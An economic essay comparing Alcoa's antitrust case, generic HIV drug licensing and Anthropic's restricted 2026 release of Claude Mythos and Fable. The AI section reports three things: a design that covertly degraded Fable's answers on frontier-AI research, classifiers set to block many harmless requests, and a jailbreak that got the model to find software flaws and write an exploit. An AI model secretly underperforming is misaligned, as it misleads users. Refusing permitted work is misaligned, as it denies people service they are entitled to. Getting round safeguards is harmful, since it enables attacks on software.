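Hand first had to decide how large Alcoa's market share was. Caffey had counted recycled aluminium as competition and left out the metal that Alcoa made into products itself, which gave a share of about 33 per cent. Hand included that metal, which raised the share to 64 per cent. He also excluded recycled metal, because Alcoa had made most of it and could take its return into account when deciding how much to produce. That raised the share above 90 per cent. He thought 90 per cent was enough for a monopoly, 64 per cent doubtful and 33 per cent too little, so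 the treatment of scrap may have decided the case. Hand conceded that scrap probably limited the price Alcoa could charge.

Having a monopoly was not in itself illegal. A firm might be the last survivor in its market through "superior skill, foresight and industry", or the market might have room for only one plant. Hand held that neither exception covered Alcoa, because it had always chosen to expand ahead of demand. "Nothing compelled it to keep doubling and redoubling its capacity", he wrote, and he could think of no more effective way to exclude others than to meet each newcomer with new capacity and an experienced organisation. The government did not need to prove that Alcoa had intended anything more than to keep its position.

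Alcoa's lawyers objected that this left the company no lawful course, because the government would have accused it of restricting supply if it had let demand go unmet. "He'd get us either way", the Alcoa attorney Leon Hickman said of Hand's approach, as quoted in a presentation by George David Smith. Hand's account of how growth keeps rivals out fits the example above, but it is harder to defend as a rule of conduct, since the surest way to comply would have been to build less and charge more.

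Alcoa could also point to its profits, which had averaged about 10 per cent a year on invested capital, much like United Shoe's. Hand replied that nobody knew how much of this came from ingot, and that a modest profit did not prove that prices were as low as they could have been. He added that Congress wanted to preserve competition for its own sake, because people thought that a secure monopoly grows lazy. Alcoa's eightfold growth does not fit that belief well.

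Hand found Alcoa's monopoly illegal but did not order a break-up. By March 1945 the government owned more than half the country's smelting capacity, and he wanted to see who would get those plants.

### The government builds, and Alcoa operates

In May 1941, as America rearmed, federal officials asked Alcoa for a plan to supply another 300 million pounds of aluminium a year. One of Alcoa's suggestions was that the government build a smelter for Alcoa to run for twenty years, on the understanding that the smelter's output would not harm private producers after the emergency.

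That August, Alcoa signed a contract with the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed and owned war factories. The government would pay for the plants and own them, and Alcoa would choose the sites, build the plants and lease them from the government. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman called the contract "entirely too favorable to Alcoa", and a revised version in December removed some of Alcoa's rights to veto what the government did with ore and alumina. The government eventually spent about $620 million on aluminium plants of all kinds.

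Alcoa spent about another $225 million on its own plants between 1940 and early 1945, but special wartime tax write-offs saved it about $139 million. The government therefore also paid for much of the expansion Alcoa owned.

The first new competitor, the foil maker Reynolds Metals, entered before most of these plants existed. It opened smelters in Alabama and Washington state in 1941 with a federal loan and power from two federal agencies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration. The table shows American output of new aluminium, in millions of pounds a year, with smelting capacity in the last row.

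| | Alcoa's own plants | Government plants run by Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser | Alcoa's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 327 | none | none | none | 100% |
| March 1944 | 828 | 1,293 | 202, including Olin | none | 36% |
| 1947 | 638 | none | 320 | 185 | 56% |
| 1948 | 652 | none | 338 | 256 | 52% |
| Capacity, 1950 | 740 | none | 450 | 265 | 51% |

In 1944 Alcoa still ran plants that made 91 per cent of the country's new aluminium, but it owned plants that made only 36 per cent. The government could change the structure of the industry by choosing new tenants for its plants.

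### Handing the plants to Reynolds and Kaiser

The Surplus Property Act of 1944 directed officials to sell war plants in ways that discouraged monopoly and helped new firms. Alcoa's leases on the government's plants ran until 1947 and 1948, by which time potential entrants might have lost interest. But the government could cancel the leases if production fell below 40 per cent of capacity over six months, and as war orders shrank in 1945, production fell just below that level. In August the Surplus Property Board, headed by Stuart Symington, gave notice that the leases would be cancelled.

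Alcoa favoured a plan to buy several of the plants and have the board advise the court to accept an Alcoa share of up to 75 per cent, but the board rejected it. Alcoa also offered to lease the large alumina plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, on better financial terms than the government later got from Reynolds. The Justice Department advised against accepting because the deal would have strengthened the monopoly, so the government gave up rent in order to create a competitor.

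Anyone else who took over Hurricane Creek needed Alcoa's patents, including one on a process that made low-grade Arkansas ore usable and saved $10 to $12 per ton of alumina. In January 1946 Symington publicly accused Alcoa of using its patents to block a lease to Reynolds. Within days Alcoa offered free licences on its alumina patents, provided that licensees let it use their improvements for free. Reynolds took the plant in April.

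A wider settlement in 1948 made six of the eleven patents that Alcoa's own patent lawyer considered competitively important royalty-free and set low royalties on the others. Reynolds and Kaiser together paid Alcoa less than $475,000 in royalties between the start of 1947 and the middle of 1949. Knox later struck out the condition about improvements. Under that condition, Alcoa would also have received any invention by Reynolds, so Reynolds could never have used one to get ahead of its largest competitor.

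Kaiser, then called Permanente Metals, leased a smelter and an alumina plant in 1946 and bought another smelter in 1947. In 1949 both companies bought the main plants they had been leasing, with 5 per cent down and the rest paid over 25 years at 4 per cent interest. They could pay in aluminium for the government's stockpile. Knox estimated that the ten plants they bought that year were worth about $73 million more than the price. The entrants came to own plants they had leased, whereas users of a public AI computing programme typically get only time on someone else's machines.

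### What the court added

Public money financed the new capacity. In 1950 Reynolds and Kaiser could smelt about 715 million pounds a year. Former government plants had 78 per cent of that capacity, and the two smelters Reynolds had built with its federal loan had the rest. Knox concluded that competition in smelting was "due, almost entirely, to the disposal program".

The judgment helped in less direct ways. It supported the Justice Department's advice against selling plants to Alcoa, although the 1944 act also discouraged such sales. The threat of a break-up, which lasted until 1950, probably made Alcoa more accommodating too. It lent Reynolds alumina during a shortage in 1946, and it estimated that it gave up $5 million of profit in 1948 by selling independent manufacturers metal that it could have processed itself. But the case also made Alcoa cautious in ways that hurt its rivals. In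 1947 Reynolds, short of cash, asked Alcoa to buy 25 million pounds of surplus metal, and Alcoa declined on its lawyers' advice.

In 1950 Knox declined to break up Alcoa. He doubted that a piece of it could survive against Reynolds and Kaiser, which had bought their plants so cheaply, and he worried about weakening a defence industry. He was more concerned about Aluminium Limited. Its metal cost 8.28 cents a pound to make, and the tariff, which had fallen to 2 cents, brought that to 10.28 cents. Alcoa's cost was 10.51 cents, Reynolds's 11.04 and Kaiser's 11.63. Limited could have been the strongest competitor, but Alcoa had bought 61 per cent of the new metal Limited sold in the United States since 1946. Smith describes the court's remedy as effectively separating Alcoa and Limited.

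### Three firms and no fourth

A shortage of cheap electricity limited this countermeasure. The government had built nine smelters, but Reynolds and Kaiser took only four, with about two fifths of the capacity. At two of the others, electricity had cost about 0.65 cents per kilowatt-hour during the war, or 6.5 cents per pound of metal, while Alcoa's total cost per pound in 1947 was 9.4 cents. Cheap power from federal dams on the Columbia River supplied all of Kaiser's smelting and two of Reynolds's four plants, but Knox expected no more of it to be available for aluminium for eight to ten years and saw no likelihood of a fourth producer.

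Manufacturers that bought raw metal gained less choice of supplier than the market shares suggest. Reynolds and Kaiser earned more by turning their aluminium into sheet and other products, so they sold little of it as ingot. Of the new metal that independent manufacturers bought from the three American producers, Alcoa still supplied 88 per cent in 1947 and 82 per cent in the first nine months of 1949. Kaiser also bought 92 per cent of its bauxite from Alcoa in its first three years.

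Prices don't show a clear gain either. Independent manufacturers paid Alcoa an average of 14.8 cents a pound in 1947, 15.6 in 1948 and 17.4 in 1949, while its production cost rose by only about 1.1 cents, though part of the price rise may reflect a different mix of metal. The gap between price and production cost was 6.9 cents in 1949, compared with 4.6 cents in 1933, when Alcoa had no American rival but had just come under investigation. Most prices had risen steeply since 1933, so the gap may not have widened in real terms. For much of 1948 recycled aluminium sold for more than new metal, which suggests that Alcoa was charging less than buyers would have paid.

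The government was not satisfied with the result. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, District Judge Cashin (1957) had to decide whether to give the government five more years to ask for further measures. According to Smith, the court's oversight of Alcoa ended that year, and the plant sales had created an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

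## HIV medicines and the price of exclusion

Companies entering the aluminium industry needed a smelter and a dam. For HIV medicines around 2000, getting permission to use other companies' patents was harder than getting a chemical plant.

Without treatment, HIV destroys the immune system and nearly always kills. In the 1990s doctors learned to control it with a daily combination of three antiretroviral drugs. The combination cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year in the United States, according to a 2001 statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, published by Scoop. About 95 per cent of people with HIV lived in developing countries, where annual output per person ranged from $140 to $6,190. Only 611,000 people worldwide were on treatment in 2000, according to *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (Burrone, Gotham and colleagues, 2019).

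### Why companies did not sell cheaply to the poor

The price had little to do with the cost of making the pills. By 2008 Indian manufacturers were selling a three-drug combination for $74 a year. A company that charged $10,400 in America and a few hundred dollars in Africa could have profited in both places. But the companies feared that traders might ship cheap pills back to rich countries, and that health services there might demand the African price.

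Even a small risk that low African prices would reduce profits in rich countries mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns $50 a year on each African patient and $10,000 on each American one. If one in every 200 African treatments were resold in the United States and replaced an American sale, the loss would cancel the profit on all 200. Now suppose the company has 100,000 patients in rich countries at $10,400 each, and their health services use the African price to negotiate a 5 per cent discount. The company would lose $52 million, as much as it would earn from 1.04 million African patients.

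The discounts that companies did offer fit these fears. Under the Accelerating Access Initiative, a United Nations scheme, five companies negotiated prices with individual countries. MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001) reports that Senegal paid between $1,008 and $1,821 per patient a year, and that the companies refused to disclose what Uganda and Rwanda paid. Secrecy made it harder for rich countries to ask for the same price, but it also kept African governments from comparing offers, so it doesn't prove what the companies feared.

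### Cipla's offer

India did not grant patents on medicines as products until 2005, so its manufacturers could legally make drugs that other companies had patented elsewhere. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination to MSF for $350 a year and to governments for $600.

The drugs, stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, belonged to three different companies. None of these companies could combine all three drugs in one pill without the others' agreement, but an Indian manufacturer could. The single pill was easier to take and cheaper. Waning, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment*, found that one version cost 60 per cent less when it appeared than the three separate generic tablets had cost the year before.

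The table shows the price of a year's treatment. The figures for 2000 and August 2001 come from MSF (2001), the 2003 figure from Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India* (2003), and the 2008 figures from Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon's *A lifeline to treatment* (2010).

| Date | Seller | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Brand companies, American price | $10,439 |
| July 2000 | Brazilian manufacturers | $2,767 |
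| Early 2001 | Brand companies, to Senegal | $1,008–1,821 |
| February 2001 | Cipla, to MSF | $350 |
| August 2001 | Brand companies, discounted | $712 |
| August 2001 | Ranbaxy, another Indian manufacturer | $287 |
| December 2003 | Cipla, to MSF and other organisations | $140 |
| 2008 | Indian manufacturers, median price paid | $74 |
| 2008 | Brand companies, to the poorest countries | $331 |

Brand companies had cut their prices for Senegal by more than 80 per cent before Cipla made its offer, so Cipla's offer did not cause the whole fall. But Brazilian generics were already on sale by then, and the brand price kept falling as more Indian firms entered. Published offers were also lower than what most buyers paid. In 2003 the median price that donor-funded buyers paid Indian firms was still $414 (in 2008 dollars).

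### The South African lawsuit and the Doha Declaration

Patents in a country could keep out cheap Indian pills. In 1998 about forty drug companies sued the South African government over a law that let it import patented medicines from countries where they were sold for less. Such imports undermine price discrimination, because medicines sold at a low price in one country can be resold in another. Two days after Cipla's offer, the Treatment Action Campaign's *Cipla Offers HIV/AIDS Anti-Retrovirals at R400.00 Per Month* (2001) named drug companies' patents as the only major obstacle left and called for compulsory licences. The companies dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world.

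That November, the member states of the World Trade Organization met in Doha. Their 1995 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, required members to protect patents on medicines but already allowed compulsory licences. The Doha Declaration confirmed that governments could use these licences to protect public health. Each country decides for itself what counts as an emergency (Martin-Bassols, Serra-Burriel and Vokinger 2026, *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*).

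The declaration gave governments political cover more than new powers, and it helped some countries more than others. A compulsory licence normally serves the home market, so it is little use to a country without a drug industry. WTO members later added a procedure for making drugs under licence for export, but *TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021) reports that only Rwanda has benefited, when a Canadian manufacturer supplied it in 2008. The United States also continued to put countries that issued licences on a trade watch list.

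### What the licences achieved in Brazil and Thailand

Brazil began guaranteeing free HIV treatment in 1996. It made older drugs itself and threatened compulsory licences on patented ones. Between 1998 and 2004 the number of patients rose 2.5-fold while spending per patient fell by more than 73 per cent, according to *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil*. Total spending on the drugs fell by about a third (2.5 × 0.27 = 0.68). In May 2007, after talks with the patent holder failed, the government issued a compulsory licence for the drug efavirenz. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the saving at about $30 million a year.

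Thailand issued licences on seven drugs for HIV and other diseases between 2006 and 2008. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* cites estimates that the licences could save about $370 million and bring treatment to 84,158 more patients over five years, though the patient figure is mostly a projection.

Comparing prices before and after a licence overstates its effect, because HIV drugs were getting cheaper in most of the world anyway. One review of 24 licences found that prices fell by 66 to 74 per cent, but it had no comparison group. Martin-Bassols and colleagues compared prices and sales in 11 countries that had issued 39 licences on 21 HIV drugs with those in 61 countries that had issued none. After a licence, prices fell by 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies) and sales rose by 0.21, both modest changes. Thailand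 issued 20 of the 39 licences, and in the other ten countries sales rose by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance.

These estimates probably miss part of the effect. The sales data leave out central government tenders and donor programmes, which supply many patients in poorer countries. The estimates also cover only licences that governments issued, and *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* notes that a public threat alone has sometimes led a patent holder to offer a discount or voluntary licence. If companies cut prices in the comparison countries to discourage them from following Thailand, the measured effect of the Thai licences would be too small.

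### Who paid for the pills

At $350 a year, treatment still cost more than twice the output per person of the poorest countries. Foreign donors filled much of the gap, mainly through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the American programme PEPFAR and the purchasing agency UNITAID.

Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon traced 17,646 donor-funded purchases of HIV medicines by 115 countries. Recorded purchases grew from $2.3 million in 2003 to $463 million in 2008, though part of that growth came from better reporting. The number of Indian manufacturers selling to these buyers rose from four to ten, and by 2008 they supplied 87 per cent of the volume.

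Donors sometimes slowed access to generic drugs. PEPFAR paid only for drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The World Health Organization (WHO) approved the first generic three-in-one pill in 2003, but the FDA approved none until 2006, so PEPFAR's patients waited about three years longer for one.

The effects of donors' money and competition on HIV drug prices are hard to separate, because donors' orders attracted the competing manufacturers. For children's HIV drugs, *An analysis of volumes, prices and pricing trends* found that between 2004 and 2012 a 10 per cent larger volume was associated with a price only 1 per cent lower, while brand versions cost 72 per cent more than generics. This suggests that bulk buying without rival manufacturers would probably have lowered prices much less.

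Cheap drugs also made the donors' budgets sufficient. About 4 million people in developing countries had received treatment by the end of 2008. At the American price, a year's drugs for all of them would have cost over $41 billion, while donors spent about $10 billion on the whole HIV response in 2007. At the Indian price, the drugs would have cost about $300 million. At the brand companies' price of $331 per person, they would have cost about $1.3 billion, which donors could also have afforded. Price discrimination therefore became workable, but only after generic competition had shown how low the price could go.

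### The Medicines Patent Pool

After India began granting product patents in 2005, its manufacturers could no longer freely copy new drugs. Meanwhile, the WHO was moving patients off stavudine because of its side effects. In 2008, Indian versions of the newer tenofovir-based combinations cost $246 to $309 a year, at least three times as much as the older stavudine-based combination.

UNITAID set up the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010 to deal with this problem. The pool asks a patent holder for a licence covering a list of developing countries, then offers the same terms to any qualified generic manufacturer. More than 60 per cent of its licences are royalty-free, and most of the others charge about 5 per cent of sales. The patent holder keeps its rich markets while generic firms supply the cheap part of the market, so the licence is in effect price discrimination by contract. As in the case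 described earlier, licensing pays because the licensee reaches buyers whom the holder can't.

Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, studied 173 products for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared licensing after a drug entered the Medicines Patent Pool for a given country with licensing for drugs and countries that stayed outside it. About 13 per cent of the drug-country pairs outside the pool had at least one licensed generic manufacturer. Entering the pool raised the chance of having one by 66 percentage points, a five-fold increase.

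Galasso and Schankerman tested whether the pool had simply chosen drugs that manufacturers already wanted. The pool negotiated for all the drugs it had hoped to license in 2010 but obtained fewer than half. When they used the failed negotiations as the comparison, the gain was still 60 points. They also compared countries just above and just below the income level at which companies tend to refuse inclusion, and again found a large effect.

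Sales rose much less than licences. Using figures for 32 mostly middle-income countries, Galasso and Schankerman worked out the chance that a licensee actually launched the drug:

| | Chance of a licence | Chance of a launch, given a licence | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the pool | 11% | 62% | 7% |
| In the pool | 84% | 12% | 10% |

A pool licence can cover more than 100 countries, and a manufacturer takes the whole list even if it plans to sell in only a few. Launches also take time. The pool licensed the HIV drug dolutegravir in April 2014, and Cipla and Mylan, both generic manufacturers, signed up within a few months, but they shipped nothing to developing countries before spring 2017. Meanwhile some patent holders withdrew, so for the first four years patients in a pool country were about 20 per cent less likely to find anyone selling the drug.

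From the fifth year, the quantity sold was about 61 per cent higher, while revenue hardly changed. If both estimates are right, the average price fell by about 38 per cent (1 − 1/1.61). This is a real gain, but much smaller than one would expect from the number of licences.

Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, also compared drugs and countries before and after they joined the pool, but looked at what public buyers purchased. Joining raised the generic share of purchases by about seven percentage points, according to UMass Amherst, Wang's university. The increase was larger where the drug was patented and smaller in sub-Saharan Africa, where most purchases were already generic.

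Wang estimates that the pool benefited buyers by $0.7 to $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2017, against $33 million in running costs. Galasso and Schankerman estimate a benefit of only $27 million, which they call an extreme lower bound because it leaves out sub-Saharan Africa and most recent licences. Wang's figure is probably closer to the truth because it covers the donor-funded purchases where most of the patients are.

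Wang found no sign that sharing patents reduced research. Companies outside the pool ran more trials that combined pooled drugs with others, and brand companies inside it moved their trials towards new compounds, though the overall increase was small. The companies that shared patents could have refused to join, and the countries on the list brought them little income, so we can't infer from this what would happen to research if governments imposed licences in rich markets.

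The pool is weakest in middle-income countries, which companies often insist on leaving out because they hope to sell there at higher prices. Thailand and Malaysia have missed out on pool licences despite having many patients. Colombia, which is outside the pool's licence for dolutegravir, issued its first compulsory licence instead. *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine* (Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price fell from 410,000 pesos to 14,000, a drop of 97 per cent.

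Compulsory licences directly account for very little of the supply of generic HIV drugs. Mermelstein and Stevens cite a study of generic HIV drug purchases in places with patents, which found that voluntary licences could apply to over 78 per cent of the volume and compulsory licences to 0.25 per cent. But a patent holder has more reason to offer a voluntary licence when a government can impose a compulsory one. Critics such as the Third World Network say that companies use voluntary licences to protect weak patents that countries might otherwise have rejected.

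### Thirty-two million people on treatment

The number of people on HIV treatment rose from 611,000 in 2000 to 7.6 million in 2010 and 32.1 million at the end of 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026). At that point, treatment reached 78 per cent of all people living with HIV, but only 55 per cent of children with HIV. Deaths fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to about 570,000 in 2025. According to the WHO (2026), 21.7 million of the people on treatment are in its African region.

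The pool's share of the recent growth is large. According to Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026), its licensees have supplied 286 million monthly packs of the most widely used combination, which contains dolutegravir. That is enough to treat about 23.5 million people for a year, but it overstates how many people gained treatment because of the pool, since some would have received another drug without it.

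Rigby reported that international funding for HIV fell by 18 per cent in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades, and that the number of people on treatment grew by 2.7 per cent instead of the usual 4 per cent or so. Low drug prices have made it easier for governments to take over some of the cost, and domestic sources now provide about 60 per cent of HIV funding.

### Copying a pill and copying a model

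Cipla could make the medicines without the patent holders' help, because a patent has to disclose the invention and chemists who know a pill's formula can work out how to make it. Only the law kept competitors out, so changing it was enough to let them in.

The developer of a closed AI model keeps its weights and training methods secret. API customers see only the model's answers and can at most imitate them through distillation. A license to the developer's patents would help a competitor very little, and a government that wanted a true copy would have to order the company to hand over the weights. An open-weight model is easier to copy, as a pill is, but each user also needs chips to run it.

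Vaccines and medicines made from living cells are more like closed models than HIV medicines are, because their manufacturers rely on trade secrets and production skills as well as patents. By the end of 2021 no government had issued a compulsory licence for a vaccine, and the pool had not licensed one. The pool has since helped set up a centre in South Africa that teaches manufacturers to make mRNA vaccines, as Wang explains in The Conversation.

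Pills sold at a discount in Senegal can be resold in Paris, but an AI developer that sells through an API can cut off a reseller. The risk of resale is therefore a weaker reason for AI developers to charge poor countries the full price than it was for drug companies in 2000, although rich customers could still ask for the same discount.

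## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells its Claude models through an API, so it can decide which customers may use a new one. In April 2026 it offered its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organisations. By November anyone could buy access to a safeguarded version of Mythos Preview's successor for about a third of the price, but Anthropic still sold the version with fewer safeguards only to organisations it had vetted.

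### From fifty organisations to the public

Fortune (2026) learned of Claude Mythos in March through a data leak. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and warned that it might power cyberattacks if software makers could not test it on their own products first. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, it took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

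Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover this use.

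On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. A week later it released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for those who already had the Preview. Two smaller updates followed in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Price per million tokens, read / written |
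|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: launch partners and over 40 others | $25 / $125 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: existing Mythos users | $10 / $50 |
| 12 June | Nobody, after a US government order | none |
| 1 July | Fable 5: everyone again. Mythos 5: some US organisations | $10 / $50 |
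| 1 September | Fable 5.1: everyone. Mythos 5.1: vetted partners | $10 / $50 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2: everyone. Mythos 5.2: vetted organisations | $8 / $40 |

Axios reports the September price in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), along with a 75 per cent cut in Anthropic's charge for rereading text the model had already processed. Franzen reports the November cut in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost $50 in April, $20 in June and $16 in November.

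Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different classifiers, which are small AI systems that check each request and answer for danger. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, Fable 5 passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that cost half as much. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June.

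### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 had one more restriction, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card, its report on the model's safety tests. If a request concerned building frontier models, for example the systems that train them or the design of AI chips, Fable would give a worse answer and the user wouldn't know. Willison (2026) reprints the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. To do this, Anthropic planned to rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

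Anthropic's two reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development and that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Enforcing that rule through the model would avoid helping the developers "most willing to violate these terms".

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies had exaggerated safety concerns to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the model for others who tried to do the same. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports these reactions and Anthropic's apology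 a day after the release, in which the company said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic still limited these requests after the apology, but it now told users when Fable passed a request to Opus 4.8. This disclosure matters for competition because customers who don't know they are getting worse answers have no reason to take the work to another company's model. In Besanson's model of foreclosure, how easily customers can switch is one of the few things that keep a supplier from giving its rivals worse service, and secrecy would have removed that restraint.

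### Two restrictions by the US government

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government had heard of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many of the weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all of them could write the exploit. Anthropic had already argued in its *Statement on the US government directive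 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day the order arrived, that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the rule to everyone.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused ordinary coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Unlike Parliament's ban on exporting machines, the order treated a foreigner's use of a machine as an export even when the machine did not move. China's October draft list, by contrast, exempts access through an API.

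OpenAI faced a similar restriction two weeks later. It had planned a general release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the government's request it opened the model only to a small group on 26 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that officials approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts this as a short-term step but objects to making it "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including those defending against attacks. Quartz (2026) reports that the government approved a wider release and that OpenAI began offering Sol to the public on 9 July. Sol cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, so the job that cost $20 on Fable 5 cost $11.

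Both companies wanted to sell to more people than the government allowed, so neither restriction is much evidence about rents. But the restrictions complicate the record, because the developers did not choose some of the limits on access in June and July.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos because of the risk of misuse. Others have suggested that it was short of compute, feared distillation or wanted revenue from large businesses. Several of these reasons may have applied at once, but each would have a different effect on prices, how quickly access widens and which uses stay restricted.

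| Explanation | Price | Speed of widening | Uses that stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No premium for approved users | Follows better safeguards, or rivals selling the same capability | Hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry |
| Scarce compute | High until capacity grows | Follows new data centres or cheaper running costs | No particular subject; limits on quantity |
| Distillation | Little effect, since copying is cheap at any likely price | Slow, and slowest for customers the developer doesn't know | Bulk collection of answers, perhaps AI research |
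| Business revenue | High at first, then falling, with a premium for exclusive access | Fast, once the keenest buyers have paid | Only those that few customers would pay for |

On the day of the launch, *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run and that the real constraint was hardware. Most internet companies can serve one more user for almost nothing, but every answer from a large model uses chips that could have served someone else. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* starts from the analyst Doug O'Laughlin's version of this point, that reasoning models have brought marginal costs back.

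The worry about distillation also had a basis. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### What the prices suggest

Since 9 June, Mythos and Fable have cost the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic restricts Mythos to sell exclusive access at a premium. A shortage of chips also can't explain why Mythos has stayed closed since then. The two are one model, so tokens from each should use about the same amount of compute, and a shortage would give Anthropic no reason to vet buyers of Mythos but not of Fable.

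The April price is more ambiguous. It was two and a half times the June price, which could mean that the model was expensive to run or that Anthropic charged the most eager buyers first and cut the price later. The credits make the second explanation less likely, because $100 million spread over about 50 organisations would be up to $2 million of free use each. But free use can help win large customers, so the credits rule out only an attempt to earn much from the partners immediately, and a commercial motive remains possible.

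After June, Anthropic kept Fable 5's price unchanged for five months, although Sol was cheaper. It defended the price by arguing that a better model needs less work per task. Customers were willing to pay it, which suggests that Anthropic had some market power in general use, where it restricted access very little. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the price was rent.

Price does little to stop distillation. If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of output, buying all 32 billion tokens would cost $4 million at the April price and $1.6 million at the June price. Neither would deter a company that trains large models. A developer worried about copying would rely on knowing its customers. Anthropic knew its customers in April, but in June it sold Fable to anyone, with a classifier to catch attempts at distillation. If copying was Anthropic's main fear in April,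 the company had decided within nine weeks that it could manage the risk.

### How fast access widened

The speed of the June release casts some doubt on the misuse explanation. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it launched Fable 5 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and a widely sold model would make it more attractive to investors.

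Anthropic later said that in the month before the launch it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. This may explain the timing of the launch. The design of the safeguards may also explain it, because Anthropic could release Fable with classifiers that blocked far too much and improve them afterwards. It did this with biology, where Fable 5 at first refused almost all requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier in August cut downgrades by about 85 per cent. Access to these uses widened as the safeguards improved, as we would expect if Anthropic had restricted access to prevent misuse.

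A compute shortage is a more plausible explanation for April and May than for the summer. Besanson notes that before Claude Opus 4.7 was released in April, developers complained that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved chips to Mythos and other new models. Anthropic publicly denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson leaves the question open. Nine weeks after the April launch, though, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public, and described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic still rationed Fable when it returned in July. Subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to pay for it separately. A company with chips to spare would probably have set looser limits, but these limits were on quantity and applied to every kind of use.

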